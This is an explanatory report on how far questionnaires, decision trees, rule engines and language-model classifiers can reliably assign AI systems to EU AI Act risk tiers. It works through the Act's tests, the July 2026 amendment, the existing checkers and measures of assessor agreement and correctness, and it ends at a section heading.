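# Can questionnaires or automated tools reliably assign AI systems to risk tiers?

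## Risk tiers, the tools that assign them, and what reliable means

A risk tier is a category in a law or government policy that determines which duties apply to an artificial intelligence (AI) system. A system in a low tier may carry no special duties. In a higher tier, the maker may have to document, test and supervise the system, and in the highest, the maker may be barred from selling it. Most regimes leave the organisation that makes or uses the system to work out its tier. Governments, charities and consultancies offer questionnaires, online decision trees and, more recently, language-model tools to help.

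Most of the evidence on how well such tools work concerns the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages until 2028. Its duties fall mainly on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or commissions one, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. If a hospital buys a triage program from a software company, the company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

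### Why lawmakers use tiers, and who assigns them

The Act's definition of an AI system covers a lot of harmless software. Both a spam filter and a program that grades school-leaving exams can meet it. Equal duties for both would either regulate the spam filter needlessly or give pupils too little protection. *Rebuilding the pyramid* (Gasiola, 2025) traces the tiers to the EU principle of proportionality, under which a law may burden people only as far as its aim requires. The European Commission had similarly argued, in the impact assessment for its original proposal, that mandatory requirements for every system within the definition would be disproportionate. Tiers let lawmakers keep a wide definition while applying most of the rules to a small part of what it covers.

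EU law sorted products into risk classes before the AI Act. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) compares the Act with the Medical Device Regulation, which also assigns classes by written rules. People who classify medical devices can draw on decades of practice under that regulation and the directive before it, while those who classify AI systems have almost no precedent to consult and work with technology that is still changing.

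Article 3(2) of the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but assessors mostly don't have to calculate it. Lawmakers judged certain uses dangerous in advance and listed them, so the assessor mainly has to decide whether a system fits a description on a list. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point to one of the exceptions, the ban on systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, which applies only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Someone has to estimate that likelihood for each system, and Gasiola and colleagues found no official method for doing so in either the impact assessment or the Commission's later guidance.

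Providers classify their own systems, a process called self-classification. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the provider is responsible for deciding whether a system has a high-risk use, under the supervision of market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on sale. No authority approves the decision beforehand. The draft guidelines include worked examples to help providers, but they are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority. A deployer can legally become a provider if it gives a system that isn't high-risk a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

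The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, promotional material and technical documentation. The tier therefore depends on this stated use as well as on the software, so the same ranking algorithm can be high-risk for one stated use and carry no special duties for another.

### The AI Act's tests, in order

A hypothetical example illustrates the tests. A company in Lyon sells a program that reads CVs and ranks job applicants. The program was trained on records of past hiring decisions, and a recruiter reads the top twenty CVs it selects. The tests follow the order of a decision tree that Schnitzer and colleagues drew from the final text of the Act. Two legal experts checked the tree for correctness.

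The assessor first checks whether the Act applies. Article 2 covers systems placed on the market or put into service in the EU, and systems elsewhere whose output is used in the EU. It exempts military systems and systems for scientific research, among others. The system must also meet the definition in Article 3(1), which requires that it run on a machine, operate with some autonomy, and infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The CV ranker is in scope because it is on sale in France and infers its ranking from patterns in old records. A spreadsheet that awarded two points for each year of experience, using a formula the recruiter typed in, would probably fall outside the definition, and the assessment would end there.

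The assessor next checks the practices prohibited by Article 5. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, including harmful manipulation, social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The CV ranker does none of these things. If the company had added a module that inferred employees' moods from their webcams, the ban on workplace emotion recognition would apply unless the purpose was medical or safety-related. A system that falls under that exception is still high-risk, so an assessor who finds a prohibited practice has to check the exceptions before stopping.

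If no ban applies, the assessor checks two routes to high-risk status, the tier with the strictest requirements for AI systems that are allowed. For the Article 6(1) route, the system must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices. The product must also require a third-party conformity assessment, a check by an outside body. The CV ranker is not part of any such product.

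Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The system must match a particular use listed under one of these areas, not just operate in the area. Recruitment is among the employment uses, and the European Commission gives "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as an example. The Lyon company's product is therefore high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm, but never one that profiles people, as this one does. Excluding recruitment in its terms of service would not help the company if its brochure showed recruiters at work. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, an exclusion alone is not enough when the provider's overall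 presentation promotes the use.

The last test concerns transparency. Article 50 requires providers to tell people they are dealing with an AI system and to mark synthetic text, sound and images as artificial. Deployers must inform people they expose to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, and must disclose deepfakes. The CV ranker only processes the recruiter's documents, so these duties toward applicants don't apply. If the company adds a chatbot that asks applicants follow-up questions, the duty to disclose applies and the product remains high-risk.

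The Act sets no tier-specific duties for AI systems that remain after these tests. Article 4 still requires providers and deployers of every AI system to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Beyond that, the Act only encourages voluntary codes of conduct.

Most people learn about the Act through the Commission's pyramid of four risk levels: unacceptable, high, limited (meaning transparency duties) and minimal. A pyramid suggests that each system sits on one level, but the CV ranker with a chatbot does not. Gasiola objects that the transparency duties apply alongside the levels rather than forming one. He also argues that the pyramid omits a level for Annex III systems that escape high-risk status under Article 6(3), because the Act sets separate rules for them. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall accordingly count three main levels, leaving out limited risk. Schnitzer and colleagues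 kept four, added an "out of scope" result, and programmed their tool to be able to return high and limited risk together.

A study can understate agreement if it makes each participant choose exactly one of the four levels. If one participant rates a CV ranker with a chatbot "high" and another rates it "limited", the study records a disagreement, although each has chosen a level whose duties apply to the system.

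### What the 2026 amendment changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment is best known for its delays, which lawmakers justified by saying that technical standards for high-risk systems were late and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one harmonised standard by October 2026.

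| Rules | Apply from |
| --- | --- |
| General provisions and the eight original prohibitions | 2 February 2025 |
| Transparency duties of Article 50 | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking of synthetic content by systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| New prohibitions on AI-made intimate and child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties, Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 (before the amendment: 2 August 2026) |
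| High-risk duties, Annex I products | 2 August 2028 (before the amendment: 2 August 2027) |

A system already on the market before its high-risk date is exempt from most of these duties until its design changes significantly. If the provider intends it for public authorities, the duties apply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The Lyon company could therefore sell its ranker today, leave its design unchanged, and have no duties to a private employer's applicants under the high-risk rules in 2028, even though the system is clearly high-risk.

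The amendment also changed classification rules by prohibiting systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The Commission counts these two prohibitions as one practice. For a provider, the ban applies if such output is the system's intended purpose, or if it is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. To place an image generator in a tier, an assessor now has to judge the quality of its safeguards, which is much harder to ask about on a form than the system's purpose.

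The lawmakers rewrote the definition of a safety component for the Annex I route because, they said, the old one was not clear enough for providers to tell whether a system qualifies. Under the new text, a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Systems that serve only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes do not qualify. A program that schedules lifts to shorten waiting times would now normally not qualify, unless a fault in it could injure a passenger. Another new paragraph excludes products that need a third-party assessment solely for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

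The lawmakers also moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B. AI in machinery can still be high-risk under Article 6(1), but its detailed requirements will come through the EU's machinery law, by 2 August 2028. The lawmakers did not change Article 6(2), Article 6(3) or Annex III, so the answer for the CV ranker is the same and only the date has changed.

### Four kinds of tool

The simplest aid is a decision tree, a fixed sequence of questions in which each answer determines what comes next. Schnitzer and colleagues' version has about ten questions, some answered yes or no and others by ticking items from a list, such as the uses in Annex III. A user can see exactly which answer settled the tier, but has to interpret every legal term, deciding, for instance, whether a program has "some autonomy". An early mistake can also go undetected, because a wrong "no" at the definition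 of an AI system ends the questionnaire.

A scored form gives each answer points and assigns a tier according to the range the total falls in. Canada's federal government uses a form of this kind. Scoring works well for risks that differ by degree, but it fits the AI Act badly because a single use on the Act's Annex III list is enough to make a system high-risk, however harmless the system is otherwise. When a total is near the border between two ranges, one doubtful answer can change the tier.

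With a rule engine, the user enters facts and the software applies fixed rules to derive the tier. For the Lyon product, the facts would include "on sale in the EU", "purpose: ranking job applicants", "profiles people" and "converses with applicants". The software tests all its rules against all the facts, so the order of entry does not matter and a system can be classed as high-risk and also be subject to transparency duties. After an amendment, the owner can correct a rule and run a whole inventory of systems again. Writing the rules is the difficult part. Schnitzer and colleagues cite work by Escher and colleagues, who turned sections of the US Bankruptcy Code into software and stressed that lawyers and programmers had to do it together.

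The last type of tool is the LLM classifier, a large language model that takes a description of the system and returns a tier, usually with reasons. The user doesn't have to answer legal questions, but the result depends on what the description contains. The appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit that classified AI startups with such a tool, found that missing context and detail limited full automation and also made manual checking harder.

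The kinds differ in where a disagreement can enter.

| Tool | What the user supplies | Who interprets the legal terms | Same input, same tier? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | Answers to questions close to the legal text | Mainly the user | Yes |
| Scored form | Answers that carry points | The user, and whoever set the points | Yes |
| Rule engine | Facts about the system | The rule-writers, and the user in choosing the facts | Yes |
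| LLM classifier | A description in ordinary prose | The model | Not guaranteed |

The "yes" in the last column holds only if two users of the same decision tree give the same answers, and inspecting the software can't show whether they will give them. Tools can also be combined. For example, a language model can extract the facts from a description, and a rule engine can derive the tier from them.

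### The existing checkers and their legal force

The European Commission runs an online Compliance Checker on its AI Act Service Desk website. The Commission's *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform* presents the checker as a way for organisations to determine whether they have legal obligations under the Act. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Checker* page describes the tool as a beta version. The Commission's *Legal notice* for the site disclaims responsibility for the information there, which it calls general, not necessarily complete, accurate or up to date, and no substitute for legal advice. The *Calculator* page from CTU, the Czech telecommunications regulator, adds that the checker's output is not an official position of the Commission and recommends showing any result to a lawyer before acting on it.

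The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes a widely used private checker. It is available as a web form, the *EU AI Act Compliance Checker*, and as a flowchart, *How will the EU AI Act affect my AI system?* (2025), which organisations are meant to complete separately for each AI system. The institute states on the web form's page that it has no affiliation with the EU and recommends professional legal advice. The version whose change log runs to July 2025 follows the Act's text as of 13 June 2024, so it lacks the new prohibitions and the new definition of a safety component.

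National authorities have built their own tools. Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, offers a "compliance compass". Its slide deck *Die Risikoklassifizierung nach der KI-Verordnung* (2025) promises a result in under fifteen minutes, from questions that mirror Articles 2, 3, 5, 6 and 50. The regulator's *AI Act* page cautions that its information is non-binding and that only national courts and the Court of Justice can give binding interpretations. The Dutch government has a decision tool for public bodies, announced in Digital Government's *Decision-making tool to help comply with European AI Act* (2025). Its separate handbook, *Gids AI-verordening* (2024), warns that readers can derive no rights from it and that the text of the Act prevails. The German technical-inspection sector offers the TÜV AI Risk Navigator, which a notice on lifePR, a press-release service,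 describes as no replacement for a legal evaluation.

None of these checkers gives a provider an answer that binds an authority or a court. A company that relies on the official checker and gets the wrong tier has still misclassified its system. Such disclaimers are ordinary legal caution and aren't evidence that the tools are good or bad. That would take tests, and in 2025 Schnitzer and colleagues knew of no published systematic analysis of how effective these tools are.

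### What reliable means

For a tool that assigns risk tiers, reliability covers several properties, and a tool can have some of them without the others.

"Reliable" can mean that different assessors who classify the same system arrive at the same tier. It can also mean that the tier is correct, which is to say the one the law requires. Assessors can agree perfectly and all be wrong. For example, until 26 March 2024 a bug in the Future of Life Institute's checker kept it from showing deployers some of their obligations. Deployers who compared their results could have agreed with one another without noticing the omission.

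Disagreement does limit how accurate assessors can be, though. If two assessors give a system different tiers and only one tier is right, at least one assessor is wrong. So if they disagree on 10 per cent of systems, their average error rate must be at least 5 per cent. It can be far higher, because they may also agree on the wrong tier.

Resistance to manipulation is separate from agreement and accuracy. Suppose the Lyon company describes its ranker to a rule engine as a "document organiser" and leaves out the job applicants. The engine will apply its rules correctly to a false description and return a low tier, as it would for anyone who entered the same description. An experiment with volunteers who gain nothing from a low rating cannot reveal this weakness, even if they agree with each other and are usually right. To find it, somebody has to compare the inputs with the actual system or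 give some assessors a reason to want a particular answer.

#### Measuring agreement

Researchers could simply report the share of systems on which two assessors agree. The trouble is that some agreement comes about by luck. Two people who ticked boxes at random, each choosing "high-risk" half the time, would agree on about half of all systems. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for this:

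alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if the assessors never disagree, 0 if they disagree as often as they would by chance, and negative if they disagree more often than that. Researchers usually treat ratings with an alpha of 0.8 or more as reliable enough to use and draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.67 and 0.8. These thresholds are conventions, and a stricter one may be appropriate where mistakes could be serious, as with medical devices.

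Take twenty invented systems that assessors A and B classify independently.

| | B: high-risk | B: not high-risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A: high-risk** | 6 | 1 |
| **A: not high-risk** | 1 | 12 |

A and B disagree on 2 of the 20 systems, so the observed disagreement is 0.10. The expected disagreement is the chance that two ratings differ when drawn at random, without replacement, from all 40. Each rater labelled seven systems "high-risk", so 14 ratings are "high-risk" and 26 are "not high-risk". The chance is therefore 2 × 14 × 26 ÷ (40 × 39), or about 0.467. Alpha is 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.467, or about 0.79, which is just short of the usual standard even though the raters agree on 90 per cent of the systems.

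The next twenty systems are nearly all harmless.

| | B: high-risk | B: not high-risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A: high-risk** | 0 | 1 |
| **A: not high-risk** | 1 | 18 |

The assessors again disagree on 2 systems and agree on 90 per cent, but now only 2 of the 40 ratings are "high-risk" and 38 are "not high-risk". Two ratings drawn at random differ with a probability of 2 × 2 × 38 ÷ (40 × 39), or 0.097, so alpha is 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.097, about −0.03. If there were 100 systems, and both assessors rated 98 of them "not high-risk" but each alone rated one of the other two "high-risk", agreement would rise to 98 per cent and alpha would still be slightly below zero.

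This result makes sense, though it strikes many people as unfair. The assessors agreed because almost everything fell in one category, and two people who wrote "not high-risk" without reading the files would have agreed just as well. The assessors disagreed on the only two systems that either of them rated high-risk. The figure does not prove that they are bad at the job, since they had hardly any chance to show otherwise with this sample. If both had rated one more of the twenty systems high-risk, leaving 17 unanimous "not high-risk" verdicts, alpha would have risen to 0.46. An alpha from a small, lopsided sample therefore deserves little weight unless it is reported with the whole table.

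A random sample of AI systems will probably be lopsided, consisting mostly of harmless ones. The Commission once estimated that only 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications would face the stricter rules, a figure the Future of Life Institute repeats on its checker's page. Deliberately adding high-risk or borderline cases will make alpha more informative, but the figure will no longer describe an ordinary company's portfolio.

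Alpha also works with more than two assessors, missing data and ordered categories. If the categories are ordered, the researcher can weight a disagreement between "prohibited" and "minimal" more heavily than one between neighbouring tiers. The AI Act's duties don't fit neatly into such an order because they overlap: a high-risk system can also have transparency duties. Computing one alpha for whether a system is high-risk and another for whether transparency duties apply is cleaner.

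#### Measuring correctness

Researchers need a reference label, the tier that the study treats as correct, to score an answer as right or wrong. For the high-risk tier, precision is the share of systems a tool classifies as high-risk that really are, and recall is the share of truly high-risk systems that it identifies.

Suppose that 10 systems out of 100 are high-risk according to the reference labels. A checker flags 12 systems, and 6 of those flags are right. Its precision is 6 out of 12, or 50 per cent, and its recall is 6 out of 10, or 60 per cent. Yet it classifies 90 of the 100 systems correctly, so its maker could advertise 90 per cent accuracy. A checker that labelled every system "not high-risk" would have the same accuracy and a recall of zero.

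The checker under-classified the 4 systems it missed, placing them in a lower tier than the law requires, and over-classified the 6 that were false alarms. According to Gasiola, under-classification leaves the risks that the law was meant to control unaddressed and may expose the company to fines, while over-classification leads the company to comply with stricter rules than it needed to. The people whom a system affects, such as the applicants whose CVs are ranked, bear the harm of a missed high-risk system, but the company bears most of the expense of a false alarm. A regulator would therefore usually care more about recall, and a provider has reason to care about precision. A tool can nearly always improve one by worsening the other, since flagging more systems finds more of the high-risk ones but also raises more false alarms.

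All of these figures are only as accurate as the reference labels. A court's ruling would be the ideal label, but the high-risk duties do not apply before December 2027, so researchers have to take their labels from lawyers, expert panels or their own reading of the Act. If two competent lawyers would label the same system differently, an answer that a study counts as wrong may be a defensible reading of the law.

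## Where the legal criteria leave room for two answers

Some disagreement between assessors arises because several terms in the AI Act have two defensible readings, and the choice between them can move a system from the high-risk tier to no special duties. When a form repeats such a term, each user has to choose a reading. Rewording the term to fit one reading improves agreement, but a court may later reject that reading.

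### What counts as an AI system

Whether software meets the Act's definition of an AI system depends mainly on whether it infers how to generate its outputs. The other conditions exclude little, because the definition allows "varying levels" of autonomy and a system "may" adapt after deployment but does not have to.

The recruiter's spreadsheet that awards two points for each year of experience probably infers nothing. But suppose the recruiter got that number from a statistician who had calculated it from ten years of hiring records. One assessor could say that the spreadsheet still only multiplies and adds, so the Act doesn't apply. Another could say that the scoring rule came from data, as a machine-learning program's would, and that copying the number by hand makes no difference. The spreadsheet would then be an AI system for ranking applicants, which is high-risk.

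The European Commission notes that not every automated decision-making system meets the definition of an AI system, and refers providers to separate guidelines on that definition. A questionnaire could help by asking where a system's numbers came from, but whoever writes it would first have to decide whether their source matters.

### What counts as a safety component

The term "safety component" matters for AI built into products under the Annex I laws. The Act's original definition covered a component that "fulfils a safety function", or one whose failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property. In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission treats these as alternatives that require different evidence. The provider decides whether the system has a safety function by stating its purpose in the instructions and sales material. Whether a failure would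 be dangerous depends on how the product is built, and the provider has less control over that answer.

The Commission's example is software that tunes combustion in a household gas appliance to save energy. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the software is still a safety component if the appliance's design allows a software fault to produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. The draft applies the same reasoning to other products.

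| AI system | Stated purpose | Effect of a fault | Safety component? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lift door timing and obstacle detection | Efficient operation | Could injure a passenger | Can be |
| Lane assistance in a car | Better user experience | Could steer into a collision | Can be |
| Targeting for a crop sprayer | Using chemicals efficiently | Could spray people nearby | Can be |
| Music recommendations in a toy | Entertainment | No danger | No |
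| Smart thermostat | Comfort and energy saving | Discomfort, higher bills | Normally no |

An assessor could also reach the opposite answer about the thermostat. The Commission says that it would qualify if its failure could endanger health, and that the answer for such appliances can depend on foreseeable use by children and vulnerable people. An assessor who assumes the user is a healthy adult in a cool room will answer no, while one who assumes a frail pensioner in winter may answer yes. The Commission requires more than "a theoretical possibility" of failure but doesn't specify a probability. It also writes that a failure "would" endanger people in one paragraph and "could" in another, which are different thresholds for a fault that rarely hurts anyone.

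Machinery makers face a further difficulty because the EU's Machinery Regulation defines "safety component" differently. It sets four conditions, all of which must hold: the component is intended to perform a safety function, its manufacturer sells it separately, its failure would endanger people, and the machine can work without it or with an ordinary part in its place. Under the AI Act, either a safety function or a dangerous failure is enough. The crop sprayer's targeting software is meant to save chemicals, so it fails the machinery definition, but it can meet the AI Act's. The Commission holds that only the AI Act's definition applies when assigning the Act's tiers. An engineer used to machinery law could easily apply the wrong definition if a questionnaire says only "safety component".

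Under the July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026), the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation for systems that are high-risk under the AI Act because they are safety components. Machine builders will therefore need both meanings to comply with a single regulation. EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the change concerns AI "performing a safety function in a machine". That description omits systems like the sprayer's, which qualify only because their failure is dangerous.

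The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), rewrites the AI Act's definition and adds three paragraphs to Article 6, two of which concern safety components. Paragraph 1a excludes systems that serve only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes, and paragraph 1b brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The toy and the ordinary thermostat are now more clearly excluded, but they were the easy cases. For the gas appliance and the lift, someone still has to work out what happens when the software fails.

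These two paragraphs also leave unclear whether a risk to property alone is enough. In a recital, the lawmakers describe safety components as systems that could harm people or property, but paragraph 1b mentions only "health and safety". For example, a fault in software that optimises an unattended industrial process could burn down an empty building but injure nobody. Paragraph 1a might exclude this software as a mere optimiser, and paragraph 1b might not bring it back in. But "health and safety" could be shorthand for the recital's longer phrase, "the health and safety of persons or property", in which case the software qualifies.

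### Whether the product needs an outside check

An AI system used as a safety component is high-risk only if the product that contains it must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. Someone filling in a form cannot always answer this by looking up the product law, because the laws on toys, machinery and radio equipment let some manufacturers choose how to assess the product. They can do it themselves if they apply harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU publishes in its Official Journal, and those standards cover all the relevant safety requirements. Otherwise they need an outside body.

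Suppose toy law lets the maker of a ride-on car with AI that brakes before a collision choose between an outside check and following the standards and checking the car itself. If the maker chooses to check the car itself, a literal reading says the braking system isn't high-risk, because no outside check was required. The European Commission disagrees because the law still subjects the product to extra scrutiny before sale, which it considers decisive, and it treats compulsory standards as equivalent to an outside check. On this reading, a manufacturer's choice of procedure can't change the tier.

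The Commission has the better argument. On the literal reading, the same toy could change tier when a standards committee finished a standard, or when the manufacturer decided to follow it. The Commission also cites a recital in the new Toy Safety Regulation that says almost explicitly that opting out of the outside check should not affect the high-risk classification. The European Union has since added a sentence to Article 43(3) of the AI Act saying that high-risk status does not take away a manufacturer's choice of procedure. That sentence would be pointless if choosing self-assessment removed the product from the high-risk tier.

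A manufacturer that has always assessed its own products will honestly answer "no" to the question "Does your product require third-party assessment?" Under the Commission's reading, the questionnaire should instead ask, for example, whether the law would require an outside body to assess the product if the manufacturer did not follow the standards.

The Commission notes that manufacturers can assess the basic safety of radio equipment themselves, even without harmonised standards. If the equipment needs an outside check only because it might interfere with radio signals, that check doesn't count towards high-risk classification under the new paragraph 1c of Article 6. A wireless thermostat could therefore be a safety component, because its failure is dangerous, and still not be high-risk by this route. Someone who asks only whether it is a safety component would wrongly classify it as high-risk.

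### Replacing the pyramid with yes-or-no questions

Besides disputes over single terms, there are disputes over how the tiers fit together. *Rebuilding the pyramid*, by Gasiola of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, replaces the Commission's pyramid with a binary decision diagram, a chart of yes-or-no questions in which every path ends at exactly one risk level. The levels are unacceptable, high, "non-high" (for Annex III systems that are exempt from high-risk status) and minimal. The diagram does not cover transparency duties.

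The diagram also fills a gap in the Act, which doesn't clearly state which tier a system belongs to if it falls under an exception to the Article 5 bans. Gasiola distinguishes two sorts of exception. In the first, lawmakers decided that the benefit outweighs the risk. Emotion recognition at work, for example, is legal for medical or safety reasons, although it intrudes on workers just as much as the banned uses do. Gasiola assigns such systems directly to the high-risk tier. In the second, the risk is not excessive, as when a system exploits people's vulnerabilities without causing significant harm. Such a system goes on to the ordinary high-risk questions and may end up at minimal risk.

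The shortcut makes no difference for emotion recognition, which Annex III lists anyway, but it would matter for an excepted practice that isn't listed there. Gasiola would call that system high-risk, because otherwise a practice that lawmakers consider excessively dangerous could end up with no mandatory requirements. The provider could answer that Article 6 sets out how a system qualifies as high-risk, and that being an excepted practice is not one of the ways. Gasiola's solution is sensible policy, but a tool built on his diagram would apply his interpretation rather than a settled rule.

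The diagram's questions leave other ambiguities for the user to resolve. The user has to decide which sort of exception applies, which can be hard even for a specialist. Gasiola, for instance, cites the ban on predicting crime from profiling, Article 5(1)(d), as an example of both sorts. The user must also decide whether manipulation is "harmful" and whether the risk of an Annex III system is "significant", which the diagram treats as a single yes or no. The diagram also assumes that the software is an AI system, and Gasiola acknowledges that it does not settle whether a particular system fits one of the Act's listed descriptions.

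The questionnaire is still useful. People who give the same answers will always reach the same level, and if two people reach different levels, they can find the first question they answered differently. With the pyramid, they might not discover whether they disagreed about the system or about what the levels meant.

### What kind of judgement a tier expresses

Gasiola and colleagues argue in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that the tiers reflect a balancing decision in two steps. Calculating risk as the Act defines it, as a combination of probability and severity, may therefore not settle doubtful cases. In their account, lawmakers first weigh the possible harm to people's rights, health and safety against the purpose of the system. They then weigh the remaining risk against the burden that regulation would place on companies and authorities. They ban a system if its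 risk is excessive, impose requirements if the benefits justify the burden, and otherwise accept the risk.

Workplace emotion recognition fits this account well. The same software, inferring the same emotions from the same faces, changes tier depending on why it is used. How much it intrudes on workers could not explain the change.

The Act sometimes leaves the provider to estimate a risk, as in the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities. Gasiola and colleagues find that in such cases every part of the definition of risk leaves room for disagreement, starting with which event the probability refers to. Suppose a hiring program has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting each applicant. If the errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly rejects at least one of 500 applicants is over 99 per cent. An assessor could correctly enter either number on a form for recording the likelihood of harm.

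How an assessor combines probability with severity matters even more. On an illustrative scale where a minor harm scores 1 and a grave one scores 100, a system with a one-in-ten chance of the minor harm and one with a one-in-a-thousand chance of the grave harm both come to 0.1 if the assessor multiplies. Gasiola and colleagues think that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, which would rank the second system higher because its potential harm is graver. Their reading suits a law about fundamental rights, since a very small chance of a grave violation should not cancel out in an average. But it is a scholarly proposal, and an assessor who multiplies violates no official instruction. Gasiola and colleagues also warn that companies free to choose the method may choose the one that gives them a lower tier.

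### The Commission's draft guidelines on Article 6

The European Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, are the most substantial attempt to narrow these choices. They cover only whether a system is high-risk and rely heavily on worked examples, which the Commission says are neither exhaustive nor final.

Some of the general rules exclude common arguments for a lower tier. The European Commission states in its chapter on Annex III that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system's purpose falls under a listed use. A company that sells a CV ranker therefore can't avoid the high-risk tier by pointing out that a recruiter reads the top-ranked CVs. It also can't split the ranker into a parser, a scorer and a sorter and classify each one separately, because modules count as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. But a "genuinely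 separable" function can still fall outside the tier, so a company can still argue that its software architecture makes a function separable.

The credit scoring examples show the value and limits of this approach. Annex III covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons (people rather than companies). According to the Commission's draft, a system that assesses companies from their balance sheets is not high-risk, as long as it isn't meant to evaluate anyone's personal finances. The same holds for a system that assesses an owner who backs a loan to their company, because the company is the main beneficiary. A bank's lawyer could have argued either side of the second case before the draft answered it.

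Sole traders are harder to classify. The Commission first states that they are natural persons even in their commercial activity, and names consultants, designers and journalists as examples. It then gives the example of a system that produces a credit score for the owner of a small business that is not a legal entity, and concludes that the system does not evaluate a natural person if it uses only business data. A freelance designer fits both passages. If a lender scores her on her business accounts alone, an assessor who follows the general statement will call the system high-risk, and one who follows the example will not. An LLM classifier's answer might likewise depend on which passage it retrieved from the draft.

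*EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (Secure Privacy, 2026), a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the Commission extended the consultation on the draft by a month from its original deadline of 23 June 2026 and promised to adopt the final version by the end of the year. In early December, the draft still appears to be the current text. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 24 November 2026) lists a new draft template for fundamental rights impact assessments among the latest developments, but no final classification guidelines. The final version will need more than small corrections, because the draft explains the old definition of a safety component, which lawmakers replaced two months after the draft appeared.

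### Whether guidance and precedent will settle the disputes

Most of these disputes may well fade. Once the Commission has classified lift doors and company credit scores, thousands of providers can copy the answer. The guidelines aren't binding, but the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded expects in *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) that they will shape how national authorities read Article 6 from 2027. Secure Privacy concludes that a company whose classification contradicts them will need a file explaining why. The Commission also plans to keep collecting practical cases from companies and authorities, and it must review the Annex III list every year.

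The classification rules for medical devices also contain open terms, but manufacturers can draw on decades of practice and on court rulings. In 2017, in a case brought by the French trade association Snitem, the Court of Justice had to decide whether prescribing software could be a medical device even though it never acts on a patient's body. The software compared patients' data with the drugs a doctor was considering and warned of dangerous combinations. The court ruled that it was a device, which settled the question for makers of similar software.

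The comparison is limited, however, because doubtful classifications are more likely to come to light for medical devices. An outside body examines all but the lowest-risk devices before sale, and if it disagrees with the manufacturer about the class, the dispute goes to a public authority, whose decision others can follow. A provider that decides its AI system falls outside Annex III usually shows that decision to nobody, so a mistake sets no precedent unless an authority happens to investigate.

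Court precedents will also be slow to arrive. The high-risk duties for Annex III systems start in December 2027, and the new paragraphs on safety components apply from 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of technology regulation. Court rulings on how authorities enforce them will probably come years later. Before then, the law can change, as it did in July 2026, and make existing guidance outdated.

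Examples will probably work best for products that many companies sell in much the same form. They will help less with questions of degree, such as how likely a fault must be before it "endangers" someone, because two gas appliances with the same software can have different safety valves. An assessor can learn from an example to check the valve, but must still judge whether that particular valve is good enough.

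The classification of medical devices is largely settled, but the remaining doubts carry over into the AI Act. Under Article 6(1), medical software is high-risk if it needs an outside check, which software in the lowest class generally does not and software in a higher class does. An app that uses AI to adjust exercises after a knee operation might be in a higher class if it informs treatment decisions, and in the lowest if it only helps the patient follow a plan. The manufacturer has to settle the app's class under medical-device law before any AI Act questionnaire can return the right tier.

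## Experiments with people using questionnaires and decision trees

Experiments can measure how often people disagree over such terms and whether a questionnaire helps them. Researchers at Delft University of Technology ran an early one with sixteen participants in 2023, while the AI Act was still a draft. Hanif (2023) first described it in a master's thesis, *Enhancing AI Systems Classification Framework*, which has more detail on individual cases. *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach* (Hanif, Constantino and colleagues, 2024) reports the same experiment and results.

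### A decision tree tested on eight cases

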